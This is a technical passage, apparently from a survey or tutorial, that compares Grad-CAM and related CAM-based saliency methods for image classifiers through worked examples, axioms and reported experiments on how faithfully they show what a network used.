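### The original evidence

Much of the evidence concerned localisation. On ImageNet, for example, the localisation error with one guess was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. These figures are lower than those in the appendix because they combine ten crops of each picture. With five guesses, CAM had the lower error, at 45.14% compared with 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

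Grad-CAM's lead on first guesses came from working on a better classifier. That is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM draws better boxes or support its choice of weights. Wrong labels also count as errors, and CAM's rebuilt network had a labelling error rate about 3 percentage points higher than that of VGG-16, which Grad-CAM used. Among correctly labelled pictures, the box was wrong about 37.5% of the time with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with CAM.

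In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map lies on an object of the named class. Selvaraju and colleagues tested maps for the network's five highest-ranked classes. They also counted a hit when a map's peak fell below a threshold and the class was absent from the image. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, an earlier method that passes probabilities back through the network.

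They also ran two studies with online workers using Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Guided backpropagation maps are sharp but barely change with the class. In one study, 43 workers saw maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to name the kind each map showed. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone.

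In the other study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet for pictures that both networks had labelled correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

The naming study is somewhat relevant to faithfulness, because a map that never changes with the class cannot explain why one class outscored another. But workers would also do well if a method merely outlined the object that matched the class, regardless of what the network had used. The reliability ratings show that the maps helped people recognise the better network, but not that this network used the highlighted regions.

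Only one experiment measured faithfulness directly. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of a picture one at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation between these changes and Grad-CAM's values was 0.254, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It was 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

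The Grad-CAM paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the existing methods. The ordering of the methods supports this, but Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 with the results of covering patches is weak. Those results are also an imperfect reference, because they vary with patch size.

A case study gives the formula indirect support. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM's maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, accuracy on more balanced test pictures rose from 82% to 90%. The maps led to a useful diagnosis, although the network's tendency to label female doctors as nurses was also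 evidence of the stereotype.

Another demonstration is harder to interpret. The researchers made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability of 0.9999. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the two animals, which the researchers call robustness to adversarial noise. The localisation is good, but the map for "boxer" didn't show that the probability of that class had fallen to about 10⁻²⁰.

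### Two other weighting rules

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) objected that a plain average of the gradients favours patterns that cover a large area. In their example, three feature maps have 80 positions each and detect parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. The activation and the gradient are 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part almost disappears from the heatmap. They argue that Grad-CAM can therefore miss some objects when a picture contains several of the same class.

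Their method, Grad-CAM++, sets negative gradients to zero and gives each position its own coefficient a:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ aₖ(i, j) · max(0, ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j))

To find the coefficients, they assume that the score equals the weighted sum of the feature maps' totals, and differentiate that equation twice.

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, show that this derivation is invalid. Each class gives one equation, but every position of every feature map has an unknown coefficient, so there are infinitely many solutions. The derivation reaches a single solution by treating the coefficients as constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving ax = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that a = 2x, when the answer is a = x.

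They also found that the resulting coefficients are nearly all close to 1/2 on VGG-16, so the formula barely corrects the imbalance between large and small patterns that it was meant to correct. In effect, the method is Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging.

Lerma and Lucas tested that simpler version on 4,219 pictures by multiplying each picture by its heatmap and feeding the result to the network. The probability of the correct class was on average 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM, and 1.16 times as high with the simpler version. Most of the improvement therefore came from discarding negative gradients.

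*Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) avoids gradients by basing each feature map's weight on how much the class score falls when that map is set to zero. This requires running the network hundreds of times per picture.

### Why average the gradients?

Fu and colleagues complain that the Grad-CAM paper never clearly explains why the average gradient is the right weight. They look instead for weights that satisfy two axioms. In what follows, S is the class score, S₋ₖ is the score after setting feature map k to zero, and Tₖ = wₖ · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) is the total attribution of map k.

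- **Conservation:** the totals add up to the class score, so Σₖ Tₖ = S.
- **Removal sensitivity:** each total equals the score lost by removing that map, so Tₖ = S − S₋ₖ.

Conservation is completeness with a baseline score of zero. Fu and colleagues call removal sensitivity simply "sensitivity" and cite the 2017 paper on integrated gradients, but theirs is a different and much stricter requirement. It fixes the exact total attribution for every feature map, while the 2017 axiom requires only a nonzero attribution, and only when the input differs from the baseline in a single feature.

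The two requirements can contradict each other. Suppose a score is S = max(0, A₁ + A₂ − 1), where each feature map has a single position with a value of 1. The score is 1, and removing either map reduces it to 0. Removal sensitivity therefore gives each map 1, for a total of 2, while conservation requires a total of 1. (Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero for both activations, gives each map 1/2 and so violates removal sensitivity.) Fu and colleagues accordingly look for weights that make the combined violation as small as possible:

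φ(w) = |S − Σₖ Tₖ| + Σₖ |S − S₋ₖ − Tₖ|

To solve this, they use a property of networks whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs. Near any given picture, the score of such a network is exactly a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant:

S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + ε

Here gₖ(i, j) is the gradient of the score with respect to Aₖ(i, j), and ε comes from the constants that later layers add. The score lost by removing map k has a similar form:

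S − S₋ₖ = Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + ζₖ

The term ζₖ arises because removing one map can change the effects of the others. If ε and every ζₖ were zero, both axioms would hold for these weights, which define XGrad-CAM:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

XGrad-CAM still averages the gradients, but it counts each position in proportion to its activation. Take a feature map with activations 3, 1, 0, 0 and gradients 2, 0, 0, −1. Grad-CAM counts all four positions equally, including the −1 where the map is inactive, so its weight is 0.25. XGrad-CAM's weight is 6/4 = 1.5. Multiplying each weight by the summed activations gives the map a total attribution of 1 under Grad-CAM and 6 under XGrad-CAM. Only the XGrad-CAM total equals the sum of gradients times activations.

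The weak point is dropping ε and ζₖ. Fu and colleagues justify this with measurements over 1,000 pictures, in which the terms were small on average in the last spatial layers of five well-known networks. But no theorem guarantees that they are small. In the two-map example, ε is −1, as large in magnitude as the score, and XGrad-CAM gives a total of 2 instead of 1.

The axioms also constrain only the total attribution for each feature map, not how it is distributed across the image. In the four-position example, XGrad-CAM assigns 1.5 to the second position although the gradient there is zero. After the software removes negative values and rescales the map, the displayed values no longer add up to the class score.

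### How much do the axioms improve the maps?

Fu and colleagues compared four methods on VGG-16. Lower numbers are better for the two violations and higher numbers for the next two columns.

| Method | Conservation violation | Removal sensitivity violation | Class discrimination | Confidence drop | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.303 | 0.030 | 0.709 | 0.469 | 0.021 |
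| Grad-CAM++ | far above 1 | far above 1 | 0.308 | 0.494 | 0.022 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.145 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.484 | 0.735 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.051 | 0.008 | 0.702 | 0.491 | 0.021 |

The conservation figures are relative to the class score. Grad-CAM's totals missed the score by 30% on average, and XGrad-CAM's by 5%. The removal sensitivity figures are average gaps per feature map, in the units of the score. The layer has 512 maps, so Grad-CAM's absolute gaps add up to about 15 points. Ablation-CAM's gap is exactly zero because Fu and colleagues defined each of its weights as the score lost when a map is removed, divided by that map's total activation.

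The very large violations for Grad-CAM++ are partly due to scale. Grad-CAM++ sums gradients where Grad-CAM averages them, so its weights are many times larger. Rescaling the map for display removes that factor.

In the test of class discrimination, five people looked at guided versions of the maps for 100 photographs, each with exactly two classes of object. They said which class the map highlighted, and "both" and "none" counted as wrong answers. Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and XGrad-CAM practically tied, so following the axioms more closely didn't help here. Grad-CAM++ did much worse because it often highlighted both classes.

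The confidence drop is the relative fall in the network's probability after masking the brightest 20% of the heatmap. XGrad-CAM beat Grad-CAM by 0.022, and these two and Ablation-CAM rank in the same order here as they do for conservation. But Grad-CAM++ had the largest drop, despite being by far the worst on both axioms. Fu and colleagues explain that ImageNet pictures usually contain one class of object, so this test cannot penalise a map for highlighting the wrong class. Their mask also fades pixels in proportion to the heatmap's values, so a map with a broad bright area hides more of the picture than one with a narrow peak.

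XGrad-CAM's advantage also depends on the layer. Cai multiplied pictures by their heatmaps and measured the loss of confidence, where a lower loss is better. At the layer before VGG-16's pooling, the loss was 20.4% for XGrad-CAM and 22.7% for Grad-CAM. At ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, it was 48.4% for XGrad-CAM and 20.0% for Grad-CAM. A likely reason is that the activations there have not yet passed through a ReLU, so positive and negative values can cancel. This brings the denominator in XGrad-CAM's formula close to zero and makes the weights erratic.

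### Two axioms that XGrad-CAM also breaks

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based CAM methods generally break two further axioms. One of them, continuity, requires that two nearly identical pictures with nearly identical outputs get nearly identical explanations. In a deep ReLU network, a tiny change to the picture can switch many units on or off. The score hardly changes, but the gradients may change sharply, and so may the weights computed from them. This problem is known as shattered gradients.

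The methods also break implementation invariance, because their maps depend on the internal layer that the user selects. If a network ends in global average pooling, someone could alter its last layer to shift every feature map one position to the right, wrapping around at the edge. The averages would stay the same, so every picture would get the same scores, but the Grad-CAM heatmap would shift with the feature maps. Integrated gradients, computed on the pixels, would not change.

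### Expected Grad-CAM

XGrad-CAM averages the gradients differently but still computes them only at the picture itself. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* notes that it therefore depends on the gradients being reliable. Gradients are unreliable where the score has levelled off, which is the problem integrated gradients was designed to avoid.

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024), in *Expected Grad-CAM*, address this problem, known as saturation. An earlier variant, Integrated Grad-CAM, collected gradients on a path from a fixed baseline, but they object that this underestimates features that resemble the baseline. A dark object, for example, hardly differs from a black image. Expected Grad-CAM works as follows:

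1. Draw a baseline at random from a collection of reference pictures.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between the baseline and the picture, and compute the gradients of the class score with respect to the feature maps there.
3. Multiply these gradients by the layer's activations for the difference between the picture and the baseline, and smooth the result.
4. Repeat for many baselines and average.
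5. Average over positions to get one weight per feature map, then combine the maps as Grad-CAM does.

Buono and colleagues require the attributions that go into the weights to satisfy completeness. They do not show that completeness still holds after step 5, and in general it does not, because averaging over positions and multiplying by the activations changes the total. Their theory supports using better gradients but does not explain why Grad-CAM averages over positions. They intend their method to replace the original formula.

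The Expected Grad-CAM paper reports an infidelity on VGG-16 of 4.99 for its own method and 8.12 for Grad-CAM. Infidelity measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in the output when the input changes, and Expected Grad-CAM was designed to minimise it. HiResCAM, which uses ordinary gradients but does not average them, reached 5.73, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM does not require baselines.

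Part of their argument rests on how the maps look. They criticise other methods for highlighting the sky and part of a tree in a picture labelled "lakeside", because these have little to do with the label. But the model may use the sky to recognise a lakeside, as with the water and the duck, and then a faithful map should highlight the sky.

### ShapleyCAM

Other researchers use the Shapley value. LIFT-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues describe, treats each feature map as a player and uses DeepLIFT to approximate its Shapley value, which becomes the map's weight. Cai instead treats each position in the grid as a player, and removes a player by setting the activations at that position to zero in every feature map.

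Cai approximates the score by linearising it around the complete set of activations. Adding position (i, j) to any group of other positions then raises the score by the same amount:

Σₖ gₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

The amount is the same for every group, so it equals its average over all groups, which is the position's Shapley value under the approximation. It is also the value HiResCAM assigns to the position before removing negative values.

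Cai's framework derives HiResCAM, and it yields Grad-CAM's formula only after each gₖ(i, j) is replaced with its average over the feature map. Cai justifies this averaging separately, on practical grounds, because gradients can be noisy or vanish, while activations reliably preserve the layout of the picture. Cai accepts that averaging may lose the connection to the Shapley value. Grad-CAM keeps that connection when the layer directly precedes global average pooling, because the gradients there are already equal across each feature map.

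The linear approximation can also be poor, because it uses gradients at the full picture to predict the effect of removing most of it. If the score is A₁ · A₂, with A₁ = 2 and A₂ = 3, the approximation gives each position 6, but the correct Shapley value is 3. Cai's new method, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term that accounts for how the gradients change, which corrects both values to 3 in this example. ShapleyCAM then averages the corrected gradients over positions, as Grad-CAM does, while a version called ShapleyCAM-H leaves them unaveraged.

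In a ReLU network, the class score is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature except at the kinks and the correction would be zero. Cai applies the correction to the class score plus the logarithm of the class's probability, which has curvature because of the softmax. Cai combines the two for a separate reason. Maps for the score alone can highlight objects of other classes, such as a boxer in a map for "tiger cat", while maps for the probability fade when the network is almost certain.

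Cai's framework supports Grad-CAM's removal of negative values more directly. A positive Shapley value means a position raised the score, so the ReLU belongs after the sum over feature maps, where Grad-CAM has it. Cai finds that methods that also remove negative values earlier, including Grad-CAM++, tend to highlight the foreground consistently, and calls them good localisers rather than reliable explainers.

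Cai tested the methods on 50,000 ImageNet pictures and twelve networks. The gains from the second-order term were small. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 78.64 and ShapleyCAM 78.77 on a combined measure of how well maps preserve confidence, how consistent they are and how simple they are. Random weights scored 48.77. On Swin Transformers, most methods, including Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM, did no better than random weights when Cai used a layer earlier than the one before pooling.

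The same experiments give averaging some empirical support. On VGG-16, multiplying the picture by its heatmap reduced the network's confidence by 22.7% with Grad-CAM and 25.1% with HiResCAM. Hiding the highlighted regions reduced it by 38.7% with Grad-CAM and 35.7% with HiResCAM. Grad-CAM did better on both measures, although HiResCAM is the method that follows from the Shapley value. HiResCAM did slightly better on the combined score, 78.39 to 78.14, and more clearly better on the infidelity test of Buono and colleagues. For networks without global average pooling, the case for averaging therefore depends on which test of faithfulness one accepts.

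## Can Grad-CAM highlight what the network ignored?

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients, and applies that weight at every position. If the network treats positions differently, Grad-CAM can highlight a position that had no effect on the class score, or even one that lowered it. This can happen even in a network with a single feature map.

### An example with four activations

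Suppose the last convolutional layer produces one 2 by 2 feature map. The network multiplies each activation by that position's own weight and adds up the products to get the class score.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Weight | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 (score) |
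| Grad-CAM | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient at each position is the weight there. The four gradients average 1, so Grad-CAM's map is a copy of the feature map. It is brightest at the top right, where the activation lowered the score by 3. The next brightest position is the bottom right, where the weight is zero, so the activation of 2 had no effect on the score. The top left supplied all the evidence for the class, yet it gets only a third of the maximum brightness. Setting negative values to zero doesn't help, because this map has none.

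HiResCAM multiplies gradients and activations position by position, so its map equals the contributions. After the software removes negative values, only the top left remains highlighted.

XGrad-CAM, which Fu and colleagues derived from conservation and removal sensitivity, gives the feature map a weight of 1/6. Here it satisfies both axioms exactly, because its values add up to the score of 1 and setting the whole feature map to zero would lower the score by the same amount. But after rescaling, its heatmap is identical to Grad-CAM's. XGrad-CAM assigns 1/3 to the bottom right position, even though the score does not depend on it, and so violates the dummy property. This happens because it divides the feature map's total among the positions in proportion to their activations, regardless of how the network used them.

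Integrated gradients would give the same attributions as HiResCAM here. If we treat the four activations as the features and use a baseline of zero, the gradients stay constant along the path, so the attributions are 4, −3, 0 and 0.

Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence the network used. If the weights are instead 4, −4, 0 and 0 and the activations are 2, 0, 0 and 1, the score is 8, all of it from the top left. But the gradients average zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank.

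A real layer has hundreds of feature maps, and Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of them. The errors from different maps may partly cancel, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, trace the problem to the averaging step and propose HiResCAM to fix it. They point out that a single weight can only rescale a whole feature map or reverse all its signs. When gradients vary across the map, one activation may need to be enlarged and its neighbour's sign reversed.

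Their proof applies to networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, where every activation has its own weight for each class. The class score is then

S = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j) + b

where b is a constant. The gradient of S with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(i, j), so HiResCAM's value at position (i, j) is

Σₖ wₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

This is exactly the part of the score that comes from that position. The values over all positions add up to S − b, where b is the same for every picture. Draelos and Carin compare this to reading a regression, where each term is what one variable contributed to the prediction.

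"Contributed" here means changed the score compared with an activation of zero. In the 2 by 2 example, the bottom-left position has a weight of 1 but a HiResCAM value of 0, because its activation is 0. An activation of 1 there would have doubled the score. A HiResCAM map therefore leaves out any effect of a pattern's absence.

Draelos and Carin claim no such guarantee for other networks, including those that end in several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. They knew of no gradient-based method that was consistently class-specific and guaranteed to highlight only what the network used, for every architecture and layer. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network with a proven guarantee.

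A small example shows what can go wrong when more layers follow. Let the score depend on one activation A through two ReLUs:

S = max(0, A − 1) + max(0, 1 − A)

At A = 1.5, the score is 0.5 and the gradient is 1, so HiResCAM gives this activation a value of 1.5 and highlights it. Yet setting A to zero would raise the score to 1, so the activation lowered the class score relative to zero. HiResCAM shares this weakness with every method that relies on the gradient at a single point.

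One part of the guarantee still holds in deeper networks. If the score doesn't depend on an activation at all, the score's gradient with respect to that activation is zero. HiResCAM multiplies the activation by this gradient, so it satisfies the dummy property for the activations of whichever layer it uses. Grad-CAM can violate this property even when only one layer follows the layer it uses.

### How different are the maps on photographs?

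Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object. They used variants of two classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. Each variant replaced global average pooling with an extra convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, so the proof for HiResCAM applied. They trained the networks on 7,087 pictures with labels but no outlines, and made heatmaps for 1,449 others.

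They first measured the distance between each map and the locations that the network had used, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences. For HiResCAM, the distance is zero for every class by construction, because HiResCAM reproduces the calculation used as the reference. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet variant. These distances show that averaging changes the maps of trained networks on ordinary photographs. They are hard to interpret beyond that, since a distance of 1 could come from one badly wrong position or from slight errors in many.

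Draelos and Carin ran a study with online workers to find out how the maps differ visually. They randomly drew 250 pairs of a picture and a class, and showed the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for each pair side by side, in random order and without naming the methods. For each pair, five workers said which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, or answered that the two were similar. The study collected 3,750 answers from 42 workers.

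Workers more often chose Grad-CAM's highlight than HiResCAM's as smoother in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. For potted plants, however, they chose HiResCAM's as bigger in 68% of answers. In one potted plant picture, Grad-CAM gives the impression that the network recognised the plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM shows that it also used other parts of the scene.

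People thus tended to see Grad-CAM's map as better focused, even though it was the one that departed from the network's calculation. A user choosing between the methods by eye would usually have picked Grad-CAM. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible explanations applies here.

The segmentation scores support the same conclusion. Draelos and Carin turned each heatmap into an outline by keeping everything above a threshold, then compared it with the hand-drawn outline using intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. They picked the best threshold separately for each method, class and network so that a badly chosen threshold would not lower either method's score.

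| Average IoU, in percent | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 variant, all pairs | 31.8 | 29.1 |
| DenseNet-121 variant, all pairs | 29.4 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 variant, sofas | 36.3 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-34 variant, people | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| DenseNet-121 variant, birds | 25.4 | 31.4 |
| DenseNet-121 variant, aeroplanes | 30.6 | 35.5 |

Grad-CAM wins overall on both networks, though only narrowly on the DenseNet variant, where HiResCAM leads in 9 of the 20 classes. Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM benefits from spreading its highlight beyond the regions the network used. A classifier often needs only a distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, and a highlight that spreads beyond the face covers more of the dog. In one case they worked through step by step, Grad-CAM gave extra emphasis to feature maps that happened to cover more of the object.

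Spreading does harm when the wrong object lies next to the right one. Draelos and Carin also show maps from a network that predicts abnormalities in chest scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject a network that had based its prediction on the right organ. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

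### Why overlap with objects can't settle the matter

If IoU measured faithfulness, Grad-CAM would be the more faithful method on these networks, which contradicts the proof. Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. A correct map gets a low IoU whenever the network relied on the background, as with the duck and the water, and people make such maps largely to find out whether it did. Draelos and Carin apply the same objection to studies in which people rate how well a heatmap matches an object, because the raters are in effect estimating overlap by eye.

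IoU can still be useful for judging a network if the heatmaps come from a method with a guarantee. Draelos and Carin take HiResCAM's IoU scores of about 29% as a sign that their networks made some use of backgrounds and accompanying objects. They may be right, but a network that used only dogs' faces would also get a low IoU. The share of the highlight that falls outside the object would better distinguish the two cases.

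They also make the stronger claim that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful to a type of network. A proof is the best evidence where one exists. But a researcher can also build a network for which part of the right answer is known in advance, and check the maps against it. A single failure in such a network refutes the claim that a method highlights only what the network used.

### A network that can't see the bottom of the picture

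In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this by disconnecting part of the picture from the output. They began with a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one layer of weights that produces the class score. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², except those attached to the bottom half of the pooled feature maps, which are exactly zero. The bottom half of the picture therefore has no influence on the score, apart from some overlap at the boundary.

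Grad-CAM's value L(i, j) at any position, averaged over the random draws, has this lower bound when V is greater than 20:

E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

The feature maps are h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. Here m is the image patch the filters cover at that position, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The bound is therefore positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the disconnected half.

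The proof rests on a simple observation. The average gradient of each feature map is random, as likely to be negative as positive, and unrelated to the activations. At any position, the weighted sum of activations is therefore also as likely to be negative as positive. Setting the negative results to zero leaves a positive average, and its size depends on how strongly the filters respond to the patch. Whether the position has any connection to the output does not enter the calculation. (The number 20 comes from an inequality used to get a simple bound. The exact average is positive with fewer filters too.)

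This result is weaker than it may sound. Grad-CAM's brightness on a given disconnected patch is positive on average, but Grad-CAM highlights that patch in about half of such networks. The theorem establishes that, in an untrained network of this kind, Grad-CAM's expected brightness doesn't indicate which half of the image the network can use.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify studying untrained networks by citing research in which, under certain conditions, the weights stay close to their starting values during training. They still call this focus the theorem's main limitation, and repeat the point in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025).

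So they also trained a realistic network, a VGG-16 without its last pooling step, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 positions in front of the fully connected layers. They set all weights from the bottom 9 rows to the first fully connected layer to zero and kept them at zero throughout training, so the picture could affect the class scores only through the top 5 rows.

Each activation in those 5 rows depends on a wide area of the picture that extends well below its own square. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back to the pixels and found that only the top 170 rows of pixels could affect the network's output, which excludes the bottom 54 rows, or 24% of the picture. The network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation pictures, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. They say the loss was small because ImageNet pictures usually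 have their object in the centre.

They tested the heatmaps on two sets of 100 pictures, each with one picture per kind of animal. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows of pixels come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same kind of animal. The join is visible, so they made the second set, STACK-GEN, with an image generator. They asked it for one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind, then cropped each result so that one animal lay mostly in the blind zone.

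Their measure divides the norm of the enlarged heatmap inside the blind zone by the norm of the whole enlarged heatmap, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A method that never highlights the blind zone scores 0%. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score about 49%, because the blind zone covers 24% of the area and the square root of 0.24 is about 0.49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
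|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted the blind zone to some extent. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is less than half the score of a uniform heatmap, so its maps were weighted towards the area outside the blind zone. That score corresponds to only about 5% of the heatmap's total squared value, because the measure uses squares. But the correct figure is zero. The results also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

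XGrad-CAM did no better than Grad-CAM, as the 2 by 2 example would suggest. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which avoid gradients, had the same problem, as did Opti-CAM, which searches for the weights that keep the class score highest when the heatmap masks the picture. All three apply one weight to a whole feature map. If a feature map responds to both animals, no single weight can highlight only the one that the network used. Eigen-CAM scored worst, and its formula doesn't depend on the layers that contain the mask.

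HiResCAM must assign zero to the masked positions because they have no connection to the score, so their gradients are exactly zero. Draelos and Carin's proof covers networks that end in one fully connected layer, and this network ends in three, but this test requires only the dummy property.

The experiment also exposed a fault in HiResCAM. Its heatmaps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the network's score. The 5 connected rows of positions correspond to the top 80 rows of pixels, and enlarging the map stretches the highlight only slightly further. Pixels from there down to row 170 can influence the score through the activations above them, but HiResCAM can never show that influence. Its guarantee applies to positions in the grid of activations, but a reader who sees the enlarged heatmap over a photograph will naturally take it to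 apply to pixels.

### How far does this apply to ordinary networks?

Ordinary networks don't have a block of weights fixed at zero, and this test is harder for Grad-CAM in two ways. First, training didn't penalize the masked network for activations in the bottom 9 rows of its feature maps. In an unmasked network, a misleading activation anywhere can lower accuracy, so training tends to correct it. Second, the test pictures place an animal of the right class in the blind zone, where it activates the same filters as the animal above. The 22.7% therefore comes from a deliberately difficult case and doesn't estimate how much of a typical heatmap is wrong.

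However, the mask was not designed to defeat any particular method. Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast it with earlier work that fine-tuned networks to make Grad-CAM's maps unreliable. Grad-CAM fails because it gives a map a single weight even when the network treats the map's positions differently, and this can happen without a mask. Draelos and Carin found nonzero distances for all 20 classes in a comparison with no weights blocked. The masked network makes the error easy to recognise, but their comparison is better evidence that it occurs on everyday photographs.

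Both studies are limited to networks without global average pooling. Draelos and Carin removed it from their two networks, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues started from VGG-16, which never had it. They needed such networks because global average pooling gives every position in a feature map the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients.

When a network ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, the gradient at its last convolutional layer is the same at every position in a given feature map. That is why CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM produce the same map there, as Fu and colleagues proved. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM does too.

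Eigen-CAM is an exception because it never uses the final layer's weights. Grad-CAM++ can also differ because it discards negative gradients, and Score-CAM and Opti-CAM can differ because they get their weights from masked images.

Suppose a different network pools the four activations from the 2 by 2 example by taking their average, 1.5, and then multiplies it by 2/3. The score is again 1, and every position has a gradient of 1/6. The contributions are now 1/6, 1/2, 0 and 1/3, which is the map that XGrad-CAM gave for the original network. That map is exactly right for the network with pooling, and so is Grad-CAM's after rescaling.

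A blind zone like the one in the experiment can't arise at the last layer of such a network either, because cutting off one position of a feature map would cut off every position in that map. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks that end this way. For these, Grad-CAM avoids the error described here when applied to the activations directly before the pooling, and switching to HiResCAM brings no benefit.

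*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applies both methods to MobileNetV2, a compact classifier, using malicious programs converted into images. The two sets of heatmaps look strikingly similar. MobileNetV2 normally ends in global average pooling, which alone would explain the similarity. The paper instead attributes it to the small size of the last feature maps, 7 by 7, but the 2 by 2 example shows that a small grid does not make the methods agree.

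The choice between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM matters for earlier layers, for networks that connect each position to the output separately, and for networks that do more than label a whole picture. *On Thin Ice* (2025) explains an object detector's findings in aerial pictures of wildlife, where the animals are often small and hard to see. It uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM because both avoid averaging the gradients. LayerCAM sets negative gradients to zero and then, like HiResCAM, multiplies gradients and activations position by position. Because a detector passes its feature maps through several further layers before it scores an object, HiResCAM's values are no longer exact contributions to the score, but an activation with no influence on the detection still gets zero.

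## What does Eigen-CAM explain?

Eigen-CAM did worst of all the methods in the blind-zone experiment because its map summarises one layer's activations and does not depend on how later layers use them.

### The algorithm

Eigen-CAM starts from the table O of one layer's activations, with a row for each position and a column for each feature map. Muhammad and Yeasin compute its singular value decomposition, O = UΣVᵀ, which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns:

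O = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

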